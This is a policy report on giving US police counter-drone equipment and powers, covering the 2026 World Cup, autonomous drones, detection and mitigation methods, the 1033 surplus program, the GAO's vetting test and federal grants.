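# Equipping police against autonomous threats: military transfers, counter-drone powers and civil liberties

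## What does it mean for a defence against AI-enabled threats to pass to the police?

Counter-drone policing is the use of police, rather than soldiers, to find and stop aircraft that fly without a pilot on board. Until recently it hardly existed. Armed forces and a few national agencies had the equipment and legal powers, and a city police department that saw a suspicious drone could do little but look for its operator. Cheap drones, and lately drones that use artificial intelligence to steer themselves, have led governments to give police some of that equipment and authority. Most of the evidence below comes from the United States, which has the largest program for giving surplus military property to police, the 1033 program. Since December 2025, a US law called the SAFER SKIES Act has also let trained state and local officers bring drones down.

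Kansas City, Missouri, was one of eleven American host cities for the 2026 football World Cup. In February its leaders announced $14 million from a federal grant for defence against hostile drones. The police department has since acquired sensors that raise an alert when a drone enters restricted airspace, and radio guns that disrupt a drone's signals and force it to land, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026). In the tournament's first week the FBI counted 22 drones in the city's no-fly zones. The authorities seized 16 of them, issued at least five federal citations and arrested one person, who had outstanding warrants.

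All of this assumes that the drone has a pilot. The usual offender is someone like the 26-year-old Texan in Skores's *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (2026), who faces charges after trying to film a church in Houston. Such a person controls the drone over a radio link and is somewhere officers can find them.

Suppose instead that the drone approaching the stadium is autonomous, able to find its way or its target without a person steering it. Whoever launched it may be miles away or long gone. Irit Idan, in *The next drone threat won't look like the last*, points out that a drone navigating by its own cameras and sensors may give off no signal, in which case equipment built to sense or jam radio links would not work against it. Idan advises defence and technology companies and has a stake in the argument, but a jammer plainly cannot block a radio link that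 the drone doesn't use. The Kansas City police would have the grant, the radio guns and federal partners, but might still have no defence against such a drone and nobody to arrest. This is still hypothetical. Axios noted in June 2026 that the country had seen no drone attack like those in wars overseas.

### Five things that can pass

Capability transfer means passing military or national capability to the police. It has five components: equipment, money, training, legal authority and data. Different offices control these components on different timetables, and the police can receive any one of them without the others.

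New York's police had equipment before they had the power to use it. Newsday reported that Commissioner Jessica Tisch said in a 2026 address that the department could detect drones but lacked authority to take them down, and that it had already spent millions of dollars in anticipation of federal approval. American law distinguishes detection, which means finding, identifying or tracking a drone, or warning its operator, without affecting its flight, from mitigation, which means jamming it, taking it over, disabling it or destroying it. In May the department announced that it was buying $6.5 million of mitigation equipment. The Justice Department had not yet issued its rules for local police, as Katersky (2026) noted in *NYPD beefing up training against drone threats during the World Cup*.

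Some military equipment does not pass to the police. The armed forces have lasers that shoot drones down, but the FBI did not plan to shoot any down at the World Cup because of the danger of wreckage falling on a city, according to ABC News' *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026).

Grant money can arrive faster than its recipients can spend it well. *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency awarded $250 million to the host states 25 days after applications closed, a record for a non-disaster grant program. The trade site DroneXL (2026) traced $17.2 million of the money to New York State, including $6.46 million for New York City's police. Host cities then had only months to choose among competing systems while being "bombarded with vendors", as one federal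 official put it. The grant runs through September 2028 and does not cover upkeep after that, so a city may keep a jammer it can no longer maintain.

Training has been the most limited way of passing this defence to the police. The FBI teaches mitigation at a single school in Alabama, in a two-week residential course. The school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Until that date, these officers had no counter-drone powers of their own. The federal government had sworn them in as temporary federal officers, and they could act against a drone only under federal supervision. In June, Andrew Giuliani, the head of the White House World Cup task force, said that new legislation allowed local departments "to press the button to mitigate drones",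 as ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026) reports, but local officers were still acting under federal authority.

Legal authority matters because many ways of stopping a drone might otherwise be crimes. The Congressional Research Service explains that intercepting a drone's control signal may breach the Wiretap Act, hacking into its communications may breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and knocking it out of the sky may break the laws against destroying aircraft. Granting authority lifts those prohibitions for particular people under particular conditions. Congress did this for state and local agencies in December 2025, but it made the power depend on training and certification that no regulation had yet defined. The Justice and Homeland Security departments defined both in the July 2026 rule, which took effect in the middle of the tournament. A county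 sheriff's office can now qualify legally but have no equipment and no officer with a place on a training course.

A defence against drones includes data as well as equipment. An officer with a radio gun needs to know what else is flying, and whether the dot on the screen is a rescue helicopter or another agency's drone. CSIS judges that no single city can gather this information alone. The Department of Homeland Security warned in May that uncoordinated counter-drone systems could interfere with each other and leave gaps in coverage; one agency's sensors can blind another's. Agencies must also supply data, because the July 2026 rule obliges them to report each mitigation to the federal government within 48 hours. Police may also receive data without the means to act on it, as when a local control room gets a live track of a drone from another organisation's radar but has neither the tool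 nor the power to respond.

Besides using drones, attackers can use AI to break into a city's computer systems, including those that run hospitals and water plants. Technical staff defend these systems mostly by patching software and sharing information about attacks, which involves no force against anyone. Stopping a drone or ground robot means seizing or breaking a physical object, often above people's heads, so questions about police force arise mainly with machines that move.

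### When a transfer militarizes

Critics of such transfers usually object that they militarize the police. Assessing that objection requires a definition of militarization that can distinguish one piece of equipment from another. The most widely used definition comes from Peter Kraska's *Militarization and Policing* (2007), which treats militarism as a set of beliefs that favours force and the threat of violence as the way to solve problems. Militarization means putting those beliefs into practice, and a civilian police force militarizes as it models itself more closely on the military.

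He looks for this in four dimensions, and sets each on a scale from 1 to 12:

- Material: weapons, vehicles, equipment and advanced military technology.
- Cultural: language, appearance, beliefs and values, such as battledress uniforms.
- Organisational: command centres, and elite squads that copy special forces.
- Operational: patterns of activity, including how officers gather intelligence, supervise and handle high-risk situations.

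The state authorizes both police and armies to use force, so police have always been above the bottom of these scales. Kraska therefore calls it misguided to assert that a force simply is or is not militarized. We can instead ask how far along each scale a force is and in which direction it is moving.

A radar that a police department sets up beside a stadium to detect drones scores on the material scale, and higher than one might expect, because detection equipment is the part of the battlefield's counter-drone kit that reached the host cities largely unchanged, as CSIS observed. But a radar injures nobody, needs no elite squad and doesn't change how officers dress. If it shifts a department at all, it does so on the operational scale, which includes intelligence gathering, because sensors that watch the sky over a match can also log lawful flights over a neighbourhood for the rest of the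 year.

A signal jammer also counts as material, and it acts on the world, though against a machine rather than a person. It has a greater effect on organisation, because only certified officers may use one. New York gave the special training to its counterterrorism officers, so using a jammer involves a small specialist team. Its worst side effects, which the four scales don't cover, are that one agency's jamming can disrupt another's emergency radio network and that the drone may cause harm where it comes down.

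An armoured vehicle scores high on the material scale even if it is never used. Its effect on the other scales depends on how officers use it. Kraska accepts that some emergencies, such as the shooting at Columbine High School, demand a paramilitary response, and a vehicle that shields officers in such an emergency serves the purpose that justified buying it. He also describes a $250,000 armoured carrier that the Pittsburgh police bought with homeland security grant money. SWAT (special weapons and tactics) officers in full paramilitary dress took it on "street sweeps" through high-crime neighbourhoods. In this case, the police became more militarised on every scale at once.

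An object alone determines only the material score. Counter-drone tools look less militarised than SWAT raids on these scales, and a radar less so than a jammer. But the scales measure how closely police resemble an army. They were not designed to measure harm, legality or surveillance, so a department could score low on all four scales while collecting data it has no right to keep.

### Who polices the United States

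The United States has no national police force. Thousands of separate agencies do ordinary police work, including city police departments, county sheriffs, state police, tribal police and the agencies that run prisons. American law groups them as state, local, tribal and territorial agencies, or state and local agencies for short. Each has its own budget and answers to its own political leaders. A few federal agencies work alongside them on federal crimes, among them the FBI, part of the Justice Department, and Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security. Federal agencies do not ordinarily command local police. They can fund and train local agencies, lend them powers or attach conditions to what they give, so capability spreads unevenly from one department to the next. By July 2026, only 46 of these thousands of agencies had officers trained in mitigation.

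The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law on American soil, so soldiers may not ordinarily make arrests or carry out searches and seizures. The bar has exceptions, and governments have widened them. Kraska dates a significant erosion of the Act from the early 1980s. Military installations are one exception, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered that stretches of the Mexican border become "national defense areas" where troops have powers of arrest. *Justice Department Releases Opinion on Military Arrests Near Borders* (Beck, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that troops may also arrest people in the immediate vicinity of such an area.

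The Act does little to keep the army's equipment and methods out of policing, because it restrains soldiers and does not apply to a police officer using a radio gun. A government that wants military capability at a stadium but cannot readily use troops to police it can give that capability to the police instead.

### The dilemma

One argument for local defenders is speed. Officials who ran the World Cup's air defence estimated that they had roughly 90 seconds from detection to make a decision, CSIS reports, so a federal team can help only if it is already at the venue. Federal teams have also been scarce. According to the same analysis, venues have asked the FBI and Homeland Security for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. Not every request reflects a threat, so the ratio is a better measure of the supply of federal help than of the danger. Still, the two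 departments also cited a shortage when explaining their July 2026 rule, saying that federal resources do not match the scope of the problem, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*.

The federal government arranged cover for all 78 World Cup matches, but nobody proposes to do the same for every college game, parade and prison yard. The FBI assigned 5,000 agents to the tournament, the bureau's largest commitment to any event, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026).

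The danger that this scarcity leaves is harder to judge. CSIS assessed that very few of the drones the authorities seized during the tournament belonged to people who meant harm. The nearest thing to a deliberate attack that summer was an alleged plot against a mixed martial arts event at the White House on 14 June. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* lists drones, firearms and explosives among the supplies in the case. The eight defendants are presumed innocent, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the drones were autonomous. The case is some evidence that people will try to use drones this way, but it is weaker evidence that police need jammers, because arrests, several of them far from Washington, stopped the alleged plot.

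The argument against local defenders is that police have a record of putting emergency tools to ordinary use, known as mission creep. American police created SWAT teams for emergencies such as hostage-takings and sniper attacks. Kraska's surveys of police departments put SWAT deployments at about 3,000 a year in the early 1980s and an estimated 45,000 a year by the 2000s. More than 80 percent were drug raids, mostly surprise entries into private homes. Counter-drone teams may not follow the same pattern, since a radio gun can't be used to force entry. But keeping the equipment and trained officers in local departments, which lets them reach a stadium in time, also leaves them available for other uses on days without a match.

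The New York police planned to use their counter-drone teams first at World Cup events and then more broadly, for major events and investigations, according to *NYPD Trains Officers to Disable Drones Ahead of World Cup Events*. Criminals use drones too, so the wider use is not improper. But it extends the teams' task from guarding a known place on a known date to helping with any open investigation, and the department decided on this before the teams had worked their first match.

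## What does autonomy change about drone attacks, and which defences still work?

The radio guns that Kansas City's police bought for the World Cup act on the signals between a drone and the outside world. How long such equipment stays useful depends on how much drones rely on those signals.

An ordinary small drone depends heavily on radio and satellite signals. A radio link carries the operator's steering commands and usually brings live video back. A GPS or similar satellite receiver works out the drone's position, which lets it hover or fly home if the link drops. Some drones can do part of this work without outside signals. Motion sensors estimate how far the drone has travelled since its last known position, and software can compare the camera's view with stored maps. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a study of military drone defence, point out that such a backup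 may let a drone reach its target when satellite signals fail, but makes the drone more expensive.

### The steps of autonomy

Engineers can hand the pilot's jobs to the machine one at a time, so autonomy comes in steps:

1. With remote piloting, a person steers for the whole flight. In Ukraine a single strike by a small drone with a live video feed takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike.
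2. On a preset route, the operator enters a series of map points before launch and the drone flies from one to the next. Nobody has to steer it, but it cannot tell whether the target is still there.
3. With an assisted approach, a person chooses the target and software steers the last stretch, so losing the radio link near the end no longer saves the target.
4. With onboard target recognition, software searches the camera picture for particular kinds of object, such as vehicles. If the drone may then strike without a person's approval, it meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, a system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
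5. In a coordinated group, or swarm, the drones exchange information and adapt to one another as they fly.

A claim about "autonomous drones" can refer to drones that recognise their targets or, in the broad sense, to much simpler ones that follow a preset route.

The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence of how far armies have adopted autonomy. In March 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The study drew on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with arms manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to only about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds the country built that year. Swarms existed only in small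 experiments, and people still made the decision to strike.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, target recognition and navigation aids had become routine in Ukraine by the summer of 2026, but nobody had fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. Russia's V2U came closest. Bondar and Mande also write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which seems to contradict that judgement unless they mean systems Russia is still testing.

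A drone flown by a person can also do without radio. Russian and Ukrainian troops steer some drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind the aircraft, so these drones give off no control signal. Conversely, a drone on a preset route may still transmit. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), guidance for organisations choosing sensors, separates "semi-autonomous" drones, which follow a programmed route but can transmit, from "fully autonomous" ones, which cannot. Whether an officer's radio gun works therefore depends more on the drone's use of radio than on its autonomy.

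### Finding the drone

Drones are easiest to find when they identify themselves. American rules require most drones to broadcast Remote ID, an electronic number plate that also gives the position of the aircraft and of its operator or launch point. CISA's *Protect Critical Infrastructure and Public Gatherings*, advice from the federal agency for infrastructure security, recommends that site managers consider using receivers to pick up these broadcasts. Receivers pose no physical danger, but they reveal where lawful hobbyists are standing. The method depends on owners obeying the rules, so it is better at identifying innocent drones than at catching hostile ones.

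Radio-frequency sensors detect the control link between a drone and its operator. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 assessment by the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office, puts their range at up to 2.5 miles. The better sensors also locate the operator, which is what police most want because officers can then find the person. Radio-frequency sensors need an up-to-date library of known drone signals, and radio noise in cities shortens their range. They injure nobody, though the FAA has warned that some sensors marketed as passive contain transmitters that are only switched off in software. They cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing.

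Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, so it works whether or not the drone transmits. It has the longest range, a little over 6 miles, but it needs a clear line of sight, which buildings can block. Small drones that hover are hard to follow, and birds and swaying trees can look like drones. Because a radar transmits, it can interfere with other equipment, and each site needs its own licence. It cannot show who launched the drone or why.

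Cameras usually confirm what another sensor has found. Daylight cameras can pick out a small drone at up to about 2 miles and heat-sensing ones at about 1.3 miles, less in fog, rain or smoke. In 2019 the FAA wrote that a camera could not begin tracking an object without help from a person. The Congressional Budget Office reports that recognition software can now monitor the images without a person. Cameras searching for drones also film bystanders, which puts their privacy at risk.

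Microphones detect drones by the sound of their motors. They are cheap and work even when a drone has no radio link. Ukraine has mounted a large network of them on mobile phone towers to track Russia's Shahed attack drones and direct mobile gun teams towards them. But noise from crowds and traffic interferes with detection, and technicians must retrain the network whenever it moves, so microphones suit a border or a power station better than a football ground.

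Against a silent drone, then, police keep radar, cameras and microphones but lose the only sensor that leads them to its pilot.

### Stopping the drone

Protocol takeover does the least damage. The equipment reads the drone's control link, takes over as its pilot and lands it in a chosen spot. CSIS reports that World Cup organisers picked a system of this kind, from Sentrycs, because it doesn't disrupt other radio traffic. Protocol takeover works only if the drone has a control link whose signals the equipment can interpret.

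Jamming overwhelms a drone's radio link with noise. A jammed drone may fly home, hover or fall, depending on its design. Fixed jammers reach 1 to 2 miles and hand-held ones about 550 yards. The Congressional Budget Office counts a drone that hovers or flies home as neutralised, which is reasonable for a military base with empty ground around it. That is less reasonable over a full stadium, where the drone must still come down and jamming can also disrupt the many other signals in use.

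Spoofing sends a drone false satellite signals so that it miscalculates its position and flies off course. It can still work after the radio link has gone, provided the drone relies on satellite positioning, but it does not affect a drone that steers by its own cameras. Spoofing can also disrupt nearby ambulances, phones and aircraft, which use the same satellite signals, and officers cannot be sure where the drone will end up.

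Other methods act on the aircraft itself. Nets tangle the propellers. A net from a shoulder-fired launcher brings the drone down near where it was caught, but it works only within about 300 feet, when the drone may already be close enough to do harm. An interceptor drone can carry the net further out. The interceptor made by the company Fortem fires a net on a tether and tows the captured drone away. It was the only physical interceptor publicly known to be among the systems for the World Cup. Some interceptors ram their target instead, and the wreckage, perhaps with a live payload, falls on whatever is below.

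Guns and missiles must be aimed precisely at a very small target. Bullets that miss come down elsewhere, and the Congressional Budget Office rates missiles as a high risk near civilians.

Lasers burn through a drone's airframe. The beam must stay on one drone for tens of seconds, so a laser deals with targets one at a time. Dust or damp air weakens the beam, and a beam that misses can blind a person or damage a satellite.

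High-power microwave weapons wreck a drone's electronics with a pulse of energy. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the only technology that appears able to stop a large swarm at once. However, the weapons have a range of only a few kilometres, and the pulse can also damage other electronics nearby, which in a city could include many kinds of equipment.

The table applies these assessments to three kinds of drone. "Silent" means the drone uses no radio link, and "works" means only that the method can still affect the drone in principle.

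| Method | Radio-piloted | Silent, steering by satellite | Silent, steering by its own sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote ID receiver | Works if the owner complies | Fails | Fails |
| Radio-frequency sensor | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Radar | Works | Works | Works |
| Cameras | Work at short range | Work at short range | Work at short range |
| Microphones | Work in quiet places | Work in quiet places | Work in quiet places |
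| Protocol takeover | Works on known signals | Fails | Fails |
| Jamming the control link | Works | Fails | Fails |
| False satellite signals | Work in part | Work | Fail |
| Nets and interceptor drones | Work | Work | Work |
| Guns and missiles | Work | Work | Work |
| Lasers | Work | Work | Work |
| Microwaves | Work | Work | Work |

A mesh screen over a vulnerable spot works the same way whether a person or software is steering the drone. The table leaves screens out because they neither find nor stop drones. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of a screen at under $400,000, but notes that bad weather can damage it, that several drones together might breach it and that it suits a hangar better than a large area.

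### Does autonomy push police towards military tools?

The right-hand column of the table suggests that as drones stop relying on radio, only physical defences will still work, and these require faster decisions than people can easily make. On this argument, police will need weapons closer to the army's, and more automation, to keep defending stadiums.

Idan is right that radio methods would fail against such drones. The Congressional Budget Office, which has no commercial stake in the matter, agrees. Events in Ukraine also support this. Jamming there led both sides to adopt fibre-optic control and then move towards AI targeting, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College.

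Researchers also expect defence to become more automated. Pettyjohn and Campbell urge the Pentagon to use AI to combine data from different sensors and speed up the choice of response, because defenders usually have only minutes to find, identify and stop a drone. Such automation can still leave the decision to an officer, as software that sorts drones from birds does. But Bondar and Mande argue that software that selects and engages targets itself should count as a weapon system, whatever aircraft it commands. By that reasoning, a police system that launched a net without an officer's approval would belong in the same category as an autonomous missile launcher, even though its target was a machine.

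The Congressional Budget Office estimates that defending a military base 5 miles square with only radio sensors and jammers would cost about $13 million, close to the $14 million that Kansas City's leaders announced. A layered defence that added radar, physical interceptors and hand-held jammers would cost $74 million, plus $5 million a year to run, and the equipment might need replacing every four or five years. The layered defence would also cover a much larger area, and a stadium is smaller than a base, so the figures do not translate directly to a city. Even so, few police departments could pay for a layered defence themselves, and the rest would need help from the federal government or the armed forces.

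Pettyjohn and Campbell wrote in September 2025 that operators still piloted most drones remotely, and they rated electronic attack among the most effective defences against commercial models. Autonomy has had trouble in combat. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, described footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. It found that the Russian and Ukrainian armies had both struggled with machine learning and had chosen to build more fibre-optic drones instead.

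That finding is weaker evidence for jammers than it seems. A fibre-optic drone is not autonomous, but it is just as immune to radio equipment. Its cable limits its range and snags on obstacles, which should make it less useful in a city than on open ground, though no assessment has tested that. The finding is also from June 2025, and within a year target recognition had become routine in Ukraine.

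A better objection is that physical defences need not be military. The World Cup's organisers had access to advice from the armed forces and still chose a net, which keeps wreckage off the crowd. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force has published guidance on physically protecting infrastructure, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a note from the American water industry's security centre. Screens and nets do not make a police department resemble an army, at least not in the way lasers or missile launchers would.

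Most of the assessments also concern war. Pettyjohn and Campbell deliberately left out defence inside the United States, and the Congressional Budget Office did not examine the law or the operational rules for bases at home. Only one warning bears directly on policing. David Hambling, whose argument CTC Sentinel's *From the Editors* summarised in July 2025, holds that no single defence works well on the battlefield and that defence is harder still in peacetime, when readiness is lower and rules may forbid defenders to engage. His argument is a reason for police to be better prepared, but also a reason to doubt that military equipment would solve the problem, since armies that have it still fail to stop some drones.

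Autonomy therefore favours radar over radio sensors and nets over jammers. It gives police a reason to use lasers and microwaves only if they must stop many drones at once, and the 2025 CSIS study found no working swarm even in Ukraine. Whether police should prepare for such attacks now depends partly on what people have done with drones domestically.

### Hostile drones on the record

Most drones that cause trouble in the United States belong to careless people. The National Football League recorded about a dozen drone incursions at its stadiums in the 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023, according to CSIS, though better detection may account for some of the increase. Criminals are a smaller group but use drones more regularly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal Bureau of Prisons reports that criminal networks fly drugs, weapons and phones to inmates, and that these deliveries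 are increasing. On the Mexican border, smugglers use drones to watch officers and avoid them. General Gregory Guillot, who commands the US forces responsible for North America, says that cartel drones cross "all the time". DroneXL (2026) reports that Mexican cartels have also used attack drones that a pilot steers through a live video feed.

The most serious domestic case is the alleged plot against the mixed martial arts event at the White House on 14 June 2026. It came to light because the parents of a 19-year-old in Ohio told police about his weapon purchases and online activity, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*. Prosecutors allege that the group planned to force an evacuation by setting off explosives from small drones, then shoot officials in the fleeing crowd. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot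 to Attack* describes a plan for five teams of three, each with its own drone operator, and a budget of $1,300 for drones and explosives. One defendant allegedly told the others he had one drone and was working on more.

DroneXL concluded from the first complaints that the drones were the least developed part of the plan. Agents had seized rifles and thousands of rounds of ammunition, but the complaints described no finished explosive drone. The drone allegations became somewhat stronger a week later, when prosecutors charged a man who allegedly had experience of building and flying drones, and another who had allegedly accepted a 3D printer to make them. A grand jury indicted eight men on 9 July. Smyth and Tucker (2026) reported in *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* that it was still unclear from court records how close the group had come to being able to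 act. Two of the eight had pleaded not guilty by 16 July, the Associated Press reported in *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot to attack* (2026).

Researchers expect more attempted drone attacks. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) finds that lone attackers and small cells, including right-wing extremists and Islamic State affiliates, increasingly try to use commercial drones for surveillance, moving weapons and attacks, although these drones can carry little. The concern extends beyond the United States. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, examines the threat from domestic extremists with drones.

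None of these cases is publicly known to have involved a drone that recognised its own target or flew as part of a swarm. The alleged plan in the White House case depended on human operators. It is unclear from the prison and border reports whether some smugglers used preset routes, a lower level of autonomy available on many consumer drones, so the number of such cases is unknown. Jamming and takeover would still work in principle against the piloted drones in these cases, and radio sensors could lead officers to the people flying them.

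## Through which channels do military equipment and skills reach police?

Police get radio sensors and jammers mostly by buying them new with federal money. Rifles, trucks and armoured vehicles also reach them through older channels, some dating from the drug war of the 1980s. The channels differ in who decides on a transfer, who pays, who owns the item afterwards, what conditions apply and who checks compliance.

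### Surplus from the armed forces

The 1033 program gives police equipment that the armed forces no longer need. Congress first allowed such transfers in the defence law for fiscal years 1990 and 1991, then made the power permanent in the law for 1997, whose section 1033 gave the program its name. Under the U.S. Code's *Excess personal property* provision, the Secretary of Defense may transfer surplus property that suits police work, including small arms and ammunition. The law gives preference to agencies that want the property for work against drugs or terrorism. Congress extended this preference to border security in 2015 and disaster preparedness in 2021, and requests for rescue vehicles that can drive through floods now get the highest preference.

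A police department picks items from an online inventory and writes a justification for each. A state coordinator appointed by the governor approves or refuses the request. Staff at the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply agency, then review it, but they rely on the coordinator's judgement of what suits a department's size and mission, according to the agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs*. The Missouri Department of Public Safety's *State Plan of Operation* (2025), the agreement that police in that state must sign, limits each agency to one Humvee for every three officers and, regardless of agency size, two mine-resistant or other armoured vehicles. An agency needs at least one full-time officer to join.

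Police pay nothing for the item itself. They do pay for shipping, storage and repairs, and for sending it back.

Whether a police department owns the property it receives depends on whether that property is controlled. Controlled property has military features and includes rifles, night-vision equipment and armoured vehicles. The Pentagon has traditionally kept title to it and can recall it at any time, and police must return it when they no longer need it. Departments become the owners of uncontrolled property, which consists of things the government would sell to the public, such as office furniture, hand tools and first aid kits.

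By mid-2026 the program had transferred equipment that originally cost the military more than $8.4 billion, including $164 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Electronic Reading Room*. About 6,500 agencies take part. The military bought some of the equipment decades ago, so these figures overstate its current value. Small arms make up less than 2 percent of the items and tactical vehicles less than 1 percent. Those percentages understate the military share because a sleeping bag counts as one item, just as an armoured vehicle does.

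The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *DOD Excess Property* (2017) that federal, state and local agencies received controlled items originally worth $1.07 billion between 2013 and 2015, or about $357 million a year. In fiscal 2025, the whole program, including uncontrolled items such as office chairs, transferred less than half that amount.

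Each year, a recipient of controlled property must certify, with the authorization of its city council or another local authority, that it has published rules for using and supervising the equipment and for evaluating whether it works. It must also certify that it trains officers every year, including in constitutional rights and de-escalation. The law bans transferring bayonets, most grenades, weaponized tracked vehicles and weaponized drones to state and local police. The Defense Logistics Agency excludes further categories, including military uniforms, body armour and Kevlar helmets, so police who wear these items got them from other sources.

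Many accounts of the program mention a rule that police must use an item within a year, but not every state agreement includes it. The Montana Department of Justice tells agencies to put property into use within a year of receiving it and to keep using it for at least another year, and forbids them to request items for "speculative/possible future use". An older state agreement, *SPO 2013* (2018), sets the same deadlines. The statute contains neither, and Missouri's current agreement has no one-year deadline, though the state must certify annually that its police are using the property.

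Such a rule stops departments from hoarding equipment, but it works poorly for equipment meant for emergencies. A sheriff who obtains an armoured vehicle in case of a mass shooting will probably not face one within twelve months. Unless the state counts training as use, the sheriff must use the vehicle for something else or risk losing it.

Every participating agency counts its property once a year. Federal staff visit each state every two years to inspect a sample, and states review at least 8 percent of participating agencies annually. Police must report the loss or theft of controlled property within 24 hours. State coordinators must also investigate alleged misuse, but in routine inspections officials mainly check whether the equipment is accounted for. The department that requested the equipment is largely responsible for judging whether its officers used it well.

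Federal officials have recently loosened these arrangements, after a presidential order of April 2025 called for more surplus to go to police. Joy (2026), in *Removing roadblocks*, an article for the Defense Logistics Agency's own magazine, describes three changes:

- Since August 2025 police requests have ranked ahead of those from other outside recipients, such as firefighters, though military units still choose first.
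- Since October 2025 most uncontrolled items have become police property at once instead of after a year.
- In March 2026 the agency for the first time gave a local department full ownership of small arms. The sheriff's office in Alpena County, Michigan, received title to two weapons, and the agency is testing the process in Michigan before a wider rollout.

Participating departments hold about 40,000 small arms on the federal inventory. Once a department owns its weapons, it no longer has to report damage or modifications. That saves a good deal of paperwork, but the federal government stops keeping count of those weapons and loses the right to take them back.

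### An agency that did not exist

The GAO also tested how easily someone could cheat the program. In late 2016 its investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency, with a website, a postal address and a made-up law establishing it. They emailed an application to the program office. Staff asked for corrections and for the law, then approved the agency in early 2017 without telephoning it.

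The investigators then requested controlled items online and, in less than a week, got approval for more than 100, which the GAO valued at about $1.2 million. The items included night-vision goggles, imitation rifles and imitation pipe bombs. The GAO warned that some could become lethal if modified with commercially available parts. An investigator with false identification collected the items from three warehouses. Staff at two of them did not check the identification, and staff at one warehouse handed over 51 infrared illuminators instead of the 48 ordered.

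The test exposed the program's weakest application process, the one for federal agencies. They applied directly to the program office, whereas a fake police department would first have had to convince a state coordinator. The result therefore does not show that fake police departments could easily have joined, and state and local agencies made up about 96 percent of participants. The warehouse errors, however, could have affected any recipient.

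The Defense Logistics Agency accepted all four of the GAO's recommendations. Each federal agency must now appoint a coordinator and sign an agreement, and applicants face closer vetting. Warehouse staff received new training in checking identification and quantities. The logistics agency's inspector general ran seven probes between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged the corrections effective, and GAO closed the recommendations as implemented. This test was less independent than the original because the inspector general belongs to the agency whose controls had failed. It also covered only who receives the equipment, not how they use it.

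### Buying, borrowing and grants

The 1122 program lets police buy new equipment through federal contracts at prices the federal government has negotiated. The Colorado State Patrol's *1033 & 1122 Program* contrasts it with the 1033 program, which supplies military surplus. Congress created the 1122 program for counter-drug work in the defence law for fiscal 1994 and extended it to homeland security and emergency response in the law for fiscal 2009. According to the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, a state official confirms that each order serves one of these purposes and that the money is available. The main check on a purchase comes before the order. Police pay the full price and own the equipment, so the Pentagon has no title that would let it recall what they buy.

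A group of statutes, most of them dating from 1981, also lets the Pentagon lend equipment and facilities to police, train officers to use the equipment and share information. Congressional Research Service's *Selected Authorities to Obtain DOD Personal Property* describes temporary lending as separate from the surplus program. The Pentagon decides whether to help, may charge for its help and still owns what it lends. It may not give support that would harm military readiness, and the statutes do not let its troops make arrests or carry out searches. Lending suits costly specialist equipment that police could not maintain, and the military can take the equipment back. In early 2026, Customs and Border Protection fired a laser on loan from the military at a suspected drone near El Paso, Texas.

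Federal grants give police more choice. The main ones are homeland security grants, which paid for the Pittsburgh armoured carrier, and the Justice Department's Justice Assistance Grants. Police can also receive a share of the money and property that federal agencies seize from suspected criminals. A police department owns what it buys. Under general federal grant rules, it must use grant-funded equipment for the grant's purpose for as long as that purpose requires it, and must count the equipment at least once every two years. The grant-making agency and its auditors can check that it complies.

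### The counter-drone channels

The largest counter-drone channel is a $500 million grant program that Congress created in July 2025. Only state governments may apply, and they must pass at least 97 percent of the money to local agencies unless they can justify buying equipment for statewide use, according to FEMA's *Notice of Funding Opportunity (NOFO) Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Grant Program* (2025). The first $250 million went to the World Cup host states and the Washington area. FEMA planned to offer the other $250 million to all 56 states and territories in fiscal 2027, mainly for detection. The notice limits mitigation equipment to selected places.

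FEMA does not require local governments to contribute, so a city can acquire a system without spending its own money at first. Each project must have a link to preventing or responding to terrorism, but the equipment may also serve other emergencies if it improves readiness for terrorism. In California, Cal OES's *Notification of Subrecipient Allocation* (2026), a letter in Los Angeles city records from the state's emergency office, awarded $9,770,209 for use by June 2028.

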